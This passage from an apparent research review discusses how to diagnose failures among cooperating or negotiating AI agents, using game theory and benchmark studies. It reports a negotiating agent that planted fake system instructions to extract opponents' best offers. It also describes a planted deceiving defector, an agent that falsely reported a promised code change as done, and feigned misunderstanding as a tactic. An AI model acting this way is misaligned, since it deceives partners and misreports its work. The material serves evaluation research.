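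A broken promise is good evidence of conflict if the agent could expect to benefit at the others' expense, given what it knew when it acted. Judging by the result would be a mistake, because an agent can harm the lake by miscounting the fish while trying to save it.

In experiments where the payoffs are known, an agent's action alone often shows whether there was conflict. GPT-5.2's orders in the Diner's Dilemma, for example, would point to conflict even without any messages. A broken promise is more useful evidence when the evaluator knows roughly who gained but not how strongly the agent was tempted, which is probably usual outside the laboratory.

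An agent's record in other situations also helps, because if it breaks promises just as often when everyone wants the same outcome, another broken promise is no evidence about its aims. The results for GPT-5.2 allow a rough comparison. In the coordination game that pays according to the lowest effort, all five agents would have been best off choosing the highest effort, but no GPT-5.2 group ever did so together. They broke 15.3% of their announcements there, against 96.7% in the Diner's Dilemma, where they also failed in every round. Both rates therefore come entirely from failed rounds, and dividing them gives a likelihood ratio of about 6.3. That would be strong evidence, but it applies to one model in two games with fully known payoffs. The other two models can't be compared this way because the Llama groups rarely failed in the Diner's Dilemma and the Claude groups never failed in the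 effort game.

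## Does a failed plan show miscoordination?

A broken promise suggests that some agent wanted a different outcome. When a plan fails after all the agents discussed and accepted it, the natural conclusion is that they had the same aims but their beliefs or actions didn't match.

A failed plan doesn't necessarily show miscoordination, even if every agent accepted it. Acceptance isn't binding, so an agent can say yes to a plan it doesn't want. Agents that want the same thing can also fail because they share a false belief, with no mismatch between them.

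### Four ways for a plan to fail

| What happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agents never agreed on a plan | Miscoordination or conflict |
| They accepted the same words but understood them differently | Miscoordination |
| They followed the plan, but the plan was wrong | Competence failure |
| At least one agent accepted the plan without meaning to follow it | Conflict |

A failed plan clearly supports the argument only if the agents understood the plan differently. The transcripts can look much the same in all four cases, especially if coders treat silence as consent.

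In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program and could message its partner at any time. Software then merged the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeded only if both features worked. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent adding both features.

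In one failed run, an agent asked which of two approaches its partner would prefer. The partner never answered, and each agent continued with its own assumptions, so they had no shared plan to misunderstand. In other runs, the agents agreed explicitly on how their code would fit together but applied the agreement differently. One pair divided the work by line numbers and kept to the division, but they never discussed which parameter values to use, and the program failed even though their edits fitted together.

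*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) gives a clearer example of a shared mistake. Pairs of GPT-4o agents worked on puzzles together, and in one puzzle they had to reproduce a pattern on a grid. A checking tool reported one remaining error, but both agents declared the grids identical and blamed the tool. They shared both the goal and the mistaken belief that they had reached it.

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) deliberately introduced bad faith into a stag hunt played by four LLM agents. Each agent got 10 if all four hunted the stag. An agent that hunted hare got 3, and one that hunted the stag got nothing if any other agent hunted hare. Before each round, every agent broadcast one word. In some games, the researchers made one agent always announce "stag" and then hunt hare. An honest agent would have sent the same word, so only the defector's action revealed the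 deception. The other agents hunted the stag 98% of the time in the first round, as often as agents did in games without a defector, but only 43% of the time in the second.

The defector made full cooperation impossible, but groups could do almost as badly without one. When the researchers told agents that each would see only its two neighbours' messages, all four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds. When they hid the same messages without telling the agents, all four did so in every round. El Mir and colleagues suspect that the warning made agents worry about players whose messages they could not see, which would make the failure miscoordination. But the warning may not explain the whole difference, because the prompt without it also left out the number of players. Even when no messages were hidden, switching to that prompt raised full cooperation from 70% to 100%.

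Khatua and colleagues also read 50 of their failed runs by hand and assigned each a cause. In 42%, an agent clearly said what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it had not. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, or the pair never made a commitment that the partner could check. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions. The broken commitments have several possible causes. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it done, but the merged code lacked it. The agent may have forgotten, lost the edit or never intended to make it, though it had no obvious reason to cheat.

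### How speakers establish that they have understood each other

To tell a misunderstood plan from the other cases, a coder needs some evidence of what each agent took the plan to be. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people give each other such evidence through a process called grounding. A speaker presents something, and the listener accepts it by showing that they have understood. The contribution is complete only when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose.

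In their example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers "no". Her "have a car?" is negative evidence, a sign that she has not yet understood him, while her "no" is positive evidence that she has, because it makes sense only as a reply to his question.

People also show understanding by paying attention or saying "uh huh", but they look for stronger evidence when details matter. Clark and Brennan cite a study of calls to British directory enquiries, in which over 70% of callers repeated the telephone number they were given. People also describe the same thing in different words. When one speaker mentioned a young gentleman from the park, the other asked whether that was Joe Wright.

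A coder can look for the same signs in AI agents' messages. Grounding is probably missing if an agent accepts a detailed plan with a bare "sounds good", leaves a question unanswered, or sends a reply that does not fit the message before it. It is also doubtful when both agents keep using a word that neither has defined, such as "first" or "the main file". How much evidence of understanding to expect depends on the plan. "Fine" may be enough in reply to "I'll start now", but not to a list of coordinates. Partners can also differ in how much evidence they require, as when a father keeps checking whether his five-year-old understands the rules of a game after the child is satisfied.

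Acceptance may be weaker evidence for LLM agents than for people. Hernandez and Wilson describe agents that gave in to their partner even when they were right, or confirmed a shared understanding too early. Across 400 conversations, they found poor grounding (vague, wordy or redundant messages that failed to establish shared understanding) in 62.7% of failures and 42.1% of successes. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so poor grounding is only weak evidence that a conversation will fail. GPT-4o both held the conversations and coded them, so it had to spot its own misunderstandings.

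A request for clarification is harder to interpret because it reveals a gap in understanding and may also close it. In *CooperBench*, agents whose edits did not clash sent 2.04 planning messages for every question, while agents whose edits clashed sent 1.31. Khatua and colleagues conclude that questions are a sign of trouble. However, in tasks where each agent held half of the facts, pairs that asked questions did better.

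### What two agents lose by having to talk

Those tasks come from *The Collaboration Tax*, which measures how much worse two agents do together on problems that one could solve alone. The researchers built 32 tasks, which were spatial (such as finding a route through a maze), relational (such as tracing ancestors in a family tree), or constraint-based (such as fitting meetings into a timetable). They split each problem into two partial views, neither of which was enough to solve it.

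Two copies of the same model received one view each and exchanged messages until one ended the conversation with an answer. An LLM extracted the answer from the transcript, and a program scored it from 0 to 1. The experiment covered 11 models from seven providers, with 50 runs per task, for a total of 17,600 conversations. Agents ended about 94% of the conversations themselves, and only 4% reached the limit of 50 exchanges, so the limit explains few of the failures.

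For comparison, a single agent solved the same problems with the full information, and again with the two partial views side by side.

| Kind of task | One agent, full problem | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relational | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraint | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

A single agent's score dropped very little when it had to merge the two views. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to merge them by talking. On average, pairs lost 28% of the score that one agent achieved alone. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone on the constraint tasks, and two of the 32 tasks were too hard for a single agent to count as easy.

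To find out where the conversations went wrong, the researchers had an LLM describe 700 failures in its own words and grouped the descriptions into 16 themes. From these they derived four stages that a good conversation should contain. A judge model then coded each stage as present or absent in every conversation. Four experts coded 100 of the same conversations without knowing the scores.

| Stage | Present if | Agreement among experts (Fleiss' kappa) | Judge against expert majority (Cohen's kappa) |
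|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded claims | Every claim traces back to information that one of the agents had stated | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Questions | An agent asks its partner for a specific fact | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Combining | A message lists facts from both views before the decisive claim | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Re-checking | The receiver reworks the answer before either agent ends the conversation | 0.57 | 0.51 |

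All four stages were more common in successful conversations. At least two were missing in 67% of the failures, so it is often impossible to identify a single point of breakdown. In another 13%, no stage was missing, so the codes don't explain the failure.

The researchers then added four instructions to the prompt, one for each stage. Agents had to cite a source for every figure, ask a specific question in their second message, list the combined facts before proposing an answer, and have their partner redo the work before finishing. Together, the instructions recovered 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). The size of the gain is less certain than this interval suggests, because the main results give an average improvement of 0.079 points, while an appendix gives a rise from 0.402 to 0.439 over 31 of the tasks, about half as much.

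Leaving out one instruction at a time showed which ones mattered. The recovery fell from 38% to 10% without the instruction to re-check, to 18% without the question, and to 28% without the citations. It hardly changed without the instruction to combine the facts (36%).

### What a common goal rules out

Both agents in *The Collaboration Tax* worked towards the same score, so neither could gain at the other's expense. This makes conflict unlikely. The models could solve the problems when a single agent saw both views, so one sort of competence failure is also less likely. Miscoordination is therefore a more plausible explanation here than it would be after a failed negotiation.

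Some of the failures fit the description of miscoordination well. In a street-map task, one Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent listed its walls with rows and columns swapped, giving (1, 3) for a wall at (3, 1). Its partner corrected other coordinates but not the walls, and the pair planned a route around obstacles that were not there. The researchers coded the list as an ungrounded claim. It could equally be a mismatch of conventions, since a partner that read the column first would have placed every wall correctly.

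Other failures look more like ordinary mistakes. A DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall on one square, then declared the same square free, proposed a route through it and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner could not object. Re-checking would have caught this mistake, but it also helps agents working alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's solo score rose by 0.046 points when it had a chance to review its own answer. Since re-checking was the most valuable of the four instructions, part of the "collaboration" loss may come from individual errors that nobody caught.

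If mismatched conventions caused most of the loss, two different models should do worse together than two copies of the same model. The researchers paired GPT-4.1-nano with each of three stronger models and found that the pair's loss was closer to the stronger model's own loss than to the average of the two models' losses. This is some evidence against mismatched conventions as the main cause, but the stronger model may have made up for the mismatch.

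The prompt results also leave open whether the agents were competent. Some agents asked good questions when told to, so inability is a poor explanation for the part of the loss that the instructions recovered. But most of the loss remained, and that may be because the models are unable to track what their partner knows. The design also depends on the agents having adopted the goal they were given, which the o3 agents described earlier may not have done.

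An evaluator should be even more careful about applying the four codes elsewhere. The study contains no pairs with rival aims, so it cannot show how often such agents skip questions or refuse to combine facts. They might do so as often as agents with a common goal. A missing question would then not help distinguish miscoordination from conflicting aims, and the common goal would be the only evidence for miscoordination.

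### When each side has its own plan

In many real disputes, the agents all want an agreement but disagree about which one. Suppose A and B want to meet. A prefers the north gate and B prefers the south gate. Each gets 3 points for meeting at its preferred gate, 2 for meeting at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other.

| | B goes north | B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| A goes north | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
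| A goes south | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A suggests the north gate and B suggests the south gate. Each then writes "See you there." A goes north, B goes south, and both get nothing.

They may have been confused, each taking "there" to mean the gate it had suggested. But they may also have understood each other perfectly, with each expecting the other to give way. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will insist on the south gate. If A insists on the north gate, it gets 3 whenever B gives way, or 3(1 − *q*) on average. If A gives way, it gets 2 whenever B insists, or 2*q* on average. Insisting pays if

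3(1 − *q*) > 2*q*,

which means *q* must be below 3/5.

So insisting can be A's better choice even if it thinks B is slightly more likely to insist than to give way. If A puts the chance that B insists at 55%, insisting brings A 1.35 on average and giving way only 1.1. The same holds for B, so two agents that reason this way will both insist, and their transcript will be identical to the one that confusion produces.

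Even a contest of this kind involves a mistaken belief, because each agent underestimated the chance that the other would insist. It also involves conflict, because each was trying to get the gate that the other liked less. This is a reason to estimate the two causes separately.

The agents' actions sometimes help explain why a plan failed. If A goes south and B goes north, each has tried to accommodate the other, so a contest is very unlikely. Such failures need not be rare. If each agent insists with a probability of exactly 3/5, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. Both then give way 16% of the time and both insist 36% of the time, so they miss each other 52% of the time.

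Experiments on people suggest that rivalry is part of the problem. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, studied a game of this form in which players could announce what they planned to do. They found that one-way messages were the most effective and that two-way messages led to more clashes. If confusion were the only obstacle, two-way messages should have worked at least as well. Three rounds of two-way messages worked better than one, presumably because players had time to settle whose plan would win. When only one player speaks, there is no rival proposal. As Charness points out, the speaker also has no reason to deceive, and the outcome depends on who gets to speak.

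People also seem fairly honest about what they want. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of the game where players had private information about their preferences, and found that about 80% of messages revealed it truthfully. A claim such as "the south gate matters much more to me" is therefore informative when a person makes it, though roughly one in five may be false.

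Talking may not help LLM agents at all. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick with payoffs of 10 and 7 instead of 3 and 2. This puts the threshold for insisting at 10/17, or about 59%. Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o pairs went from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination. When each agent sent a message before every round, they improved only slightly. Llama pairs improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them.

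Buscemi and colleagues did not code the content of the messages, so they could not tell whether the agents were confused or competing. Agents told to be selfish earned less together than cooperative ones, although the payoffs and the channel were the same, which suggests competition. But the confidence intervals were wide, and the effect of messages varied with the language the agents played in.

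### When agents disagree about what is fair

An agent can also insist on its own plan because it thinks the plan is right. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "normative disagreement" for cases where agents apply different principles to choose among outcomes that would benefit everyone.

In the example of the two gates, the agents can toss a coin, which gives each of them 2.5 on average, and any principle that treats them alike would approve of this. Now suppose instead that meeting at the north gate is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, and meeting at the south gate is worth 2 to each.

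| Principle | North gate (4, 1) | South gate (2, 2) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 5 | 4 | North |
| Best result for the worse-off agent | 1 | 2 | South |
| Highest product | 4 | 4 | Coin toss (3 × 1.5 = 4.5) |

All three principles are impartial, since none of them depends on which agent is A and which is B, but agents that hold different principles can still fail to coordinate every time.

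Stastny and colleagues showed this with programs trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Unlike LLM agents, these programs exchanged no messages. Programs trained separately still cooperated well in games with one obvious cooperative outcome. In games like the one above, they did somewhat worse with a partner that used the same principle and much worse with one that used a different principle. In a game about collecting coins, some programs treated a partner's attempt to be fair as cheating and punished it.

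A human coder could make the same mistake. If B refuses the north gate and calls it unfair, the refusal looks like self-interest because B would also earn less there. The evaluator can check whether B applies the same principle when B would earn less by doing so. If B demands equal shares only when it is behind, its appeal to fairness is weak evidence of its aims.

Agents can also accept the same plan despite a normative disagreement. Suppose A and B agree to "choose the fair option", but A means the option with the highest total payoff and B means the one with equal shares. Asking what "fair" means would clear up the misunderstanding, but it would also reveal the disagreement, and the agents might still fail to cooperate. An evaluator who noticed only the misunderstanding would diagnose miscoordination and recommend better communication, which might not be enough.

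More flexible agents can avoid some of these failures. Stastny and colleagues let programs accept several principles and switch when a partner seemed to follow a different one. Two such programs failed to coordinate only if they had no principle in common. But a flexible program ends up following the principle of a partner that does not switch, so an agent has a reason to look less flexible than it is, or to pretend that it has not understood.

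### Feigned misunderstanding and deliberate vagueness

An agent can benefit from faking a communication problem before the meeting or a misunderstanding after it. Suppose B writes that it is leaving for the south gate and won't be able to read any replies. If A believes this, its best response is to go there too, and B gets its 3 points. If B instead insists on the south gate and the meeting fails, it can still write "Sorry, I thought we had said south" and keep its reputation as a cooperative partner.

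Logs can show that some of these claims are false, because they record whether a message arrived and whether the agent opened it. In *CooperBench*, every message reached the partner immediately and appeared in its next prompt, so delivery problems cannot explain an unanswered question. Logs cannot show whether the agent overlooked the question or ignored it on purpose. As Clark and Brennan note, a delay that would be damaging face to face goes unnoticed in email, so it is easy to stay silent in writing and hard for others to interpret the silence.

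Vagueness is similarly ambiguous. "Let's meet somewhere convenient" leaves B free to go south and say later that it kept to the plan. Game-show contestants who planned to defect seem to have chosen vague wording like this. But LLM agents can also be vague when they have nothing to gain from it. In one *PARLEY* puzzle, two agents had to find the differences between their pictures, and one of them could offer only "some items near the towel".

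Vagueness is more suspicious when it is selective. An agent that gives exact times and places for the parts of the plan it likes, but is vague about the rest, is evidently able to be clear. Repeated misunderstandings are also more suspicious when they favour the same agent. If honest errors are equally likely to favour either side, the probability that five in a row favour B is 1/32, or about 3%. Five such errors would be fairly strong evidence against B, unless they have a common source, such as a habit of going to whichever place was named last.

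### Follow-up messages that separate the readings

Messages sent after someone notices the mismatch tend to be the most useful, because the original exchange often fits both confusion and a contest. If A writes, "I have us at the north gate, but you wrote south. Which is it?", neither agent can plausibly claim after that not to know what the other had in mind.

| Follow-up | Suggests confusion because | Can mislead because |
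|---|---|---|
| A specific request to clarify | The agent wants to know what the plan is | It can be a way to stall |
| A repair of the agent's own earlier message | The agent wants its partner to understand | The "repair" may move the plan towards what the agent prefers |
| Quick acceptance of the rival plan | The agent cares more about meeting than about where | The agent may have lost a contest, or may agree to anything |

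The opposite sign is an agent that repeats its own proposal after the mismatch is clear. This suggests a contest over which plan to follow, but an LLM agent may just be stuck in a loop. Hernandez and Wilson saw agents resubmit answers that a tool had already rejected, even though nobody gained from it. To tell these apart, the evaluator can check whether the agent acknowledges the other plan and gives a reason for refusing it.

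Quick acceptance is weaker evidence of confusion than it looks, because an agent in a contest may also give way. In the meeting game, an agent should do so as soon as it thinks the other will insist with a probability above 3/5, however much it wanted to win. To illustrate the asymmetry with invented figures, suppose that once somebody points out the mismatch, agents accept the rival plan in 80% of cases of confusion and 40% of contests. Acceptance then favours confusion by 2 to 1, while refusal, which occurs in 20% of cases of confusion and 60% of contests, favours a contest by 3 to 1.

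Timing is another clue. An agent that was merely confused has no reason to delay and risk missing the meeting, but an agent in a contest may gain by holding out until the last moment in case the other side gives way first. If an agent reads the clarifying question at once, answers other messages, and accepts the rival plan only just before the deadline, the evaluator should consider a contest more likely than the friendly wording of the acceptance suggests.

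## What threats, concessions and failed bargains show

An agent that only wants the joint plan to succeed may still threaten its partner if it fears the partner will cheat. A threat therefore isn't enough on its own for a coder to conclude that the agents are in conflict, even though the sender is saying it may make its partner worse off.

### Threats that hold a plan together

Cooper and Kühn designed their pricing game so that cooperation depends on the fear of punishment. If both players set the high price in both periods, each earns 60 and then 120, or 180 in total. A player who undercuts with the medium price in the first period earns 114 instead of 60, and comes out ahead only by earning more than 66 in the second.

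| Prices in the second period | Cheater's total |
|---|---|
| Both high | 114 + 120 = 234 |
| Both medium | 114 + 90 = 204 |
| Both low | 114 + 30 = 144 |

Only the low price makes cheating worse than cooperating. A player who wants high prices should therefore threaten the low price and gains little by threatening the medium one.

In the version published in 2014, 346 students played 20 rounds, each with a new partner, and nobody could communicate in the first ten. By the tenth round, 86% set the low price in the first period and 4% set the high one. In the remaining rounds, one group still could not communicate, two groups picked messages from a menu, and two chatted freely. Two assistants who did not know the hypotheses coded the chats. They agreed fairly well on explicit threats (a kappa of 0.76) and less well on implicit ones (0.53).

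When players could chat only before the first period, receiving an explicit threat made them 26 percentage points less likely to break an agreement, while receiving a promise had no significant effect. Players who sent a threat were 40 points less likely to cheat, and those who sent a promise were 19 points less likely, though this may only mean that people who planned to cooperate wrote such messages. Without adjustment for other messages, players cheated in 10% of cases with an explicit threat and 35% of cases without one. Explicit threats were therefore roughly four times as common among players who kept an agreement as among those who broke it, so an evaluator who treated a threat as a sign of trouble would usually have been wrong here.

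A codebook should record the punishment named in each threat as well as the number of threats, so that the evaluator can compare the punishment with the gain from cheating. One of the menus let players say what should happen in the second period if somebody cheated. Explicit threats were more common there than in the chat (24% of pairs against 18%), but 90% of them named the medium price, which leaves the cheater with 204. These threats didn't reduce cheating. Players who received one cheated on 65% of agreements, compared with 56% for the others.

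Cooper and Kühn (2016), in *Communication and Cooperation*, repeated four of the five treatments at another university and found the same ranking. In the original experiment, cooperation under chat had declined and then recovered as threats became more common. In the repeat, cooperation was higher and players who could chat cooperated almost always from the start, so there was less change that threats could explain.

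When players in the same study took turns sending the menu messages, they reached more agreements but did not cooperate more. The content of the agreement mattered more. Among players who had agreed on the high price, 44% set it if neither player's final message made the second period depend on the first. The share was 70% if one player's final message did so and 93% if both did.

### Threats carried out

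A punishment shows that deterrence failed, because there is nothing to punish if everybody keeps the agreement. The middle column below shows how many players in the 2014 experiment still set the high price in the second period after they had kept an agreement and their partner had cheated.

| Communication | Still set the high price after being cheated | High prices in the first period |
|---|---|---|
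| Menu, first period only | 9% | Rose at first, then almost vanished |
| Menu, both periods | 33% | Rose at first, then fell to 12% |
| Chat before the first period | 45% | Fell, then recovered to 72% |
| Chat before each period | 65% | Stayed high throughout |

Players abandoned the high price most often where cooperation collapsed, and many gave no warning. In the 2016 study, most agreements on a full plan called for the high price in the second period whatever happened in the first. Of the players who had agreed to this, 82% kept to it when their partner had set the high price in the first period, but only 45% did when their partner had set the low price.

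In such a case the coder finds no threat, only a player who suddenly stops cooperating. An evaluator who looked only at the second period could easily blame the wrong player. The order of events usually shows which player was at fault, as long as the log records when each one first departed from the plan.

Players who could chat before each period cooperated the most, which is surprising. Players who can talk after somebody cheats have an incentive to forgive and return to the high price, so threats of punishment should be empty and cooperation should collapse. Players did try to forgive. After one-sided cheating, at least one player proposed the high price in 89% of conversations, and in 64% of those pairs both players then set it.

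Cooper and Kühn suggest that people kept their agreements because they disliked being reproached. Of the players who were cheated, 73% reproached their partner. One wrote "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". This is hostile but not a threat by the definition used here, because the sender doesn't say they will do anything. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The 56 players who never received a reproach cheated on only 2% of agreements and the other 20 on 49%, but reproaches go mainly to cheaters, so the grouping produces much of that difference. The 20 cheated slightly more after a reproach (52%) than before. Reproaches may not deter LLM agents at all.

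### Threats that provoke

Threats can also cause the failure, if the receiver retaliates or leaves. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. One entrant told their agent to win by "ruthless tactics". Other agents routinely walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). A coder who recorded only who ended the talks would have blamed those other agents. However, a ruthless agent probably makes worse offers as well as harsher threats, so this case doesn't show that threats alone drove the others away.

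It is hard to tell whether a threat made a negotiation fail, because the threat may come when the negotiation is already failing. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), one agent bargained for self-driving cars and another for human drivers over shares of the same road. In one failed negotiation, their combined claims rose from 105% of the road to 142% over five rounds. The agents became more hostile as their claims rose, but a threat came only at the end, so it was more likely a symptom of the failure than its cause.

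What the sender of a threat demands is also informative. A player who writes, "If you undercut me, I'll set the low price," is enforcing a plan that is good for both players. Zhou and colleagues' codebook includes a different kind of threat, "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further." This sender wants a larger share for itself, so the threat is better evidence of conflict.

Threats are harder to tell from warnings when both agents would lose. The codebook in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) covers a game in which taking too much of a resource cancels both agents' gains. It counts an explanation of this rule as a threat if the agent uses it coercively, so the coder has to guess the agent's motive.

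### Measuring concessions

Threats are rare in many transcripts, but almost every negotiation contains offers. Suppose a seller's agent will accept any price of 80 or more and a buyer's agent will pay up to 100, but neither knows the other's limit. They make these offers and then end the negotiation without a deal.

| Round | Seller asks | Seller concedes | Buyer offers | Buyer concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
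| 1 | 122 | – | 58 | – |
| 2 | 106 | 16 | 74 | 16 |
| 3 | 98 | 8 | 82 | 8 |
| 4 | 94 | 4 | 86 | 4 |
| 5 | 92 | 2 | 88 | 2 |

A coder can measure the size of these concessions, when they came, and whether the other side returned them. Each concession is half the one before in money, so the agents seem to be getting less flexible, but each is also exactly a quarter of the gap left by the previous round, which makes them seem as flexible as ever. The talks fail even though the buyer matches every concession the seller makes.

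Shrinking concessions often suggest that an agent is close to its limit. If both agents kept halving their concessions, the seller would never drop below 90 and the buyer would never go above it. Extrapolating from this pattern would put both limits at 90, which is 10 too high for the seller and 10 too low for the buyer. The pattern is also easy to fake, because a seller that wants the buyer to believe its floor is 90 can concede in just this way.

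Assuming that neither agent offers a price it would refuse, the offers show that the seller's limit is 92 or less and the buyer's is 88 or more. These limits could overlap widely or not at all. In any failed sale where neither side has taken back an earlier offer, the offers alone can't show whether a deal was possible.

When agents negotiate over several issues, their concessions can reveal their priorities. An agent that gives up server hours easily but won't move on its deadline probably cares more about the deadline. It may also be pretending to care so that it can trade a concession on the deadline for something else later. Its priorities are clearer if it turns down many server hours in exchange for a small delay, because an agent that was bluffing would be giving up a good trade.

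### The same offers with no possible deal

The seller's limit was 80 and the buyer's was 100, so both agents would have gained from either of the last two offers. A price of 92 would have given the seller a gain of 12 and the buyer a gain of 8, and a price of 88 would have reversed those gains. The agents gave up a joint gain of 20 because they were 4 apart, not because their limits were incompatible.

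Now suppose that the seller's limit is 91 and the buyer's is 89. The transcript could be exactly the same, but no price would suit them both. Unless they could have changed something besides the price, walking away would be the right decision and not a failure of cooperation. An evaluator therefore needs to know the limits before interpreting the messages. With AI agents, the limits can often be found in their instructions.

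Holding out can still be reasonable when the seller's limit is 80 and the buyer's is 100, as it was for the agents with rival plans for where to meet. The buyer gains 8 by accepting a price of 92 and 12 if the seller accepts 88, so it has reason to insist on 88 if it thinks the seller is more than 2/3 likely to give in. The seller faces the same choice, so both may insist and get nothing.

### Why bargaining fails when a better deal exists

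The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when war is costly for both sides. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average, war brings the stronger state 60 − 10 = 50 and the weaker one 40 − 10 = 30. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70.

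Fearon mainly explains why states may still fight by private information and the inability to commit. A state knows its own strength better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate it. Even if neither has private information, a state that expects to become stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that private information can make some failures unavoidable. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know their own price limit but only the range in which the other's may lie. If those ranges overlap, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises the trade or somebody has to accept a loss. A seller who admits to a limit of 80 can expect an offer just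 above 80, and so has a reason to exaggerate. Every procedure must therefore either pay people to be honest or allow some exaggeration, which prevents deals in which the gain is small.

If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the procedure that captures the largest share of the possible gains produces a sale only when the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's. About 44% of the pairs that could gain from trading would not trade, including the pair with limits of 80 and 100. Those missed deals have the smallest gains, so they account for only 16% of the total.

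The theorem holds however much the agents talk, so better communication may not fix such a failure. But it assumes that agents keep their secrets, which LLM agents don't always do. One agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening position to their best and final one. This worked well enough to make it the competition's most successful agent at claiming value.

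Failures caused by private information don't fit neatly under either miscoordination or conflict, so it makes sense to record both causes. The seller and the buyer would both have preferred a sale at 90 to no sale, but each misjudged how far the other would go. This resembles miscoordination, but it happened because their conflicting aims gave both a reason to hide their limits. Two agents that wanted only to maximise their joint gain would have stated their limits.

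| What blocked the deal | Were beliefs mistaken? | Did aims clash? | Messages one might expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Yes | Yes | Claims about limits, questions about the other's limit |
| Inability to commit | Not necessarily | Yes | Requests for guarantees, payment in stages or a third party |
| No overlap between limits | Not necessarily | Yes, but no better deal existed | Much the same as with private information |

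### Impasse between language-model agents

Zhou and colleagues ran 1,080 negotiations over the road, and 330 of them failed. Each negotiation lasted up to five rounds. In each round, both agents claimed a share, and they had a deal if the claims added up to no more than the whole road. If they never agreed, the software divided the road in proportion to each side's traffic.

Because the researchers assigned the agents' aims, there is evidence about the cause of failure that doesn't depend on the messages. The agents agreed in about 31% of negotiations when both aimed to get as much road as possible, but in all but one of 270 when both aimed to be fair. Conflicting aims are clearly a large part of why negotiations failed.

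It is less clear whether a better deal existed. Each round of delay reduced the value of a share by 10%, so the division imposed after round five was worth only 66% of the same division in round one. Both agents would have gained by agreeing to it immediately, just as Fearon's states would gain by agreeing on the likely result of a war. But the aggressive agents aimed to maximise their share. If they ignored the value lost to delay, no agreement could have been better for both, because the imposed division already allocated the whole road.

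In one failed negotiation, the agent for self-driving cars lowered its claim from 85% to 65%, while the agent for human drivers raised its claim from 30% to 50%. The total stayed at 115% in every round. Unusually, the claims themselves show that a deal was possible, because the human drivers' first claim and the other agent's last one add up to only 95%. The concessions may have come from poor calculation rather than goodwill, since by the last round the self-driving cars' agent was asking for less than the 78% they would get from the division imposed if the talks failed.

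The researchers used Gemma3-12B, the same small model that negotiated, to code the tone of each message, and compared tone with changes in the agents' claims. Tone hardly differed between successful and failed negotiations. When one agent pressed the other to move, the other pressed back 43% of the time in negotiations that succeeded and 42% in those that failed. But agents under pressure lowered their claims 52% of the time in successful negotiations and only 24% in failed ones. This difference is partly built in, because agents reach a deal by lowering their claims. Threats were too rare for the researchers to interpret.

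One of the study's patterns is "conflict escalation", in which an agent criticises or presses the other and the other then raises its claim. Among negotiations that went past the first round, it was at most 4 times as common in failures as in agreements. Across all negotiations the ratio is about 37, because the pattern occurred in all 330 failures and in only 20 of the 750 agreements. But most of those agreements came in the first round, when agents can't raise a claim. The failures lasted ten turns each and so account for 3,300 of the study's 4,958 turns. The remaining 1,658 turns are so few that at least 671 agreements must have come in round one. The pattern was therefore possible in at most 79 agreements, and it occurred in 20 of them.

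Vaccaro and colleagues analysed more than 120,000 negotiations from the competition (over 180,000 in the published paper). A language model scored each agent's instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often but got less out of each one. Dominant agents got more out of each deal, and the researchers found no significant effect on how often they reached one. Warm agents also thanked their partners more and used more positive language. Their politeness may have helped prevent impasse, but their smaller gains suggest that they may also have conceded more. Separating these explanations would require comparing warm and cold agents that made the same offers.

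Some impasses may come from a lack of competence rather than from the agents' aims or beliefs. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) reports on agents that had to write their messages in a set format. Conversations ended in impasse 74% of the time (53 of 72) when at least one agent followed the format less than half of the time, and 44% of the time (93 of 212) when both followed it at least 90% of the time. Agents that can't express an offer properly may fail to agree even if they want the same deal. But most of the conversations with poor formatting came from a single pair of models, which may be bad at bargaining regardless of the format.

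## False statements, honest errors and silence

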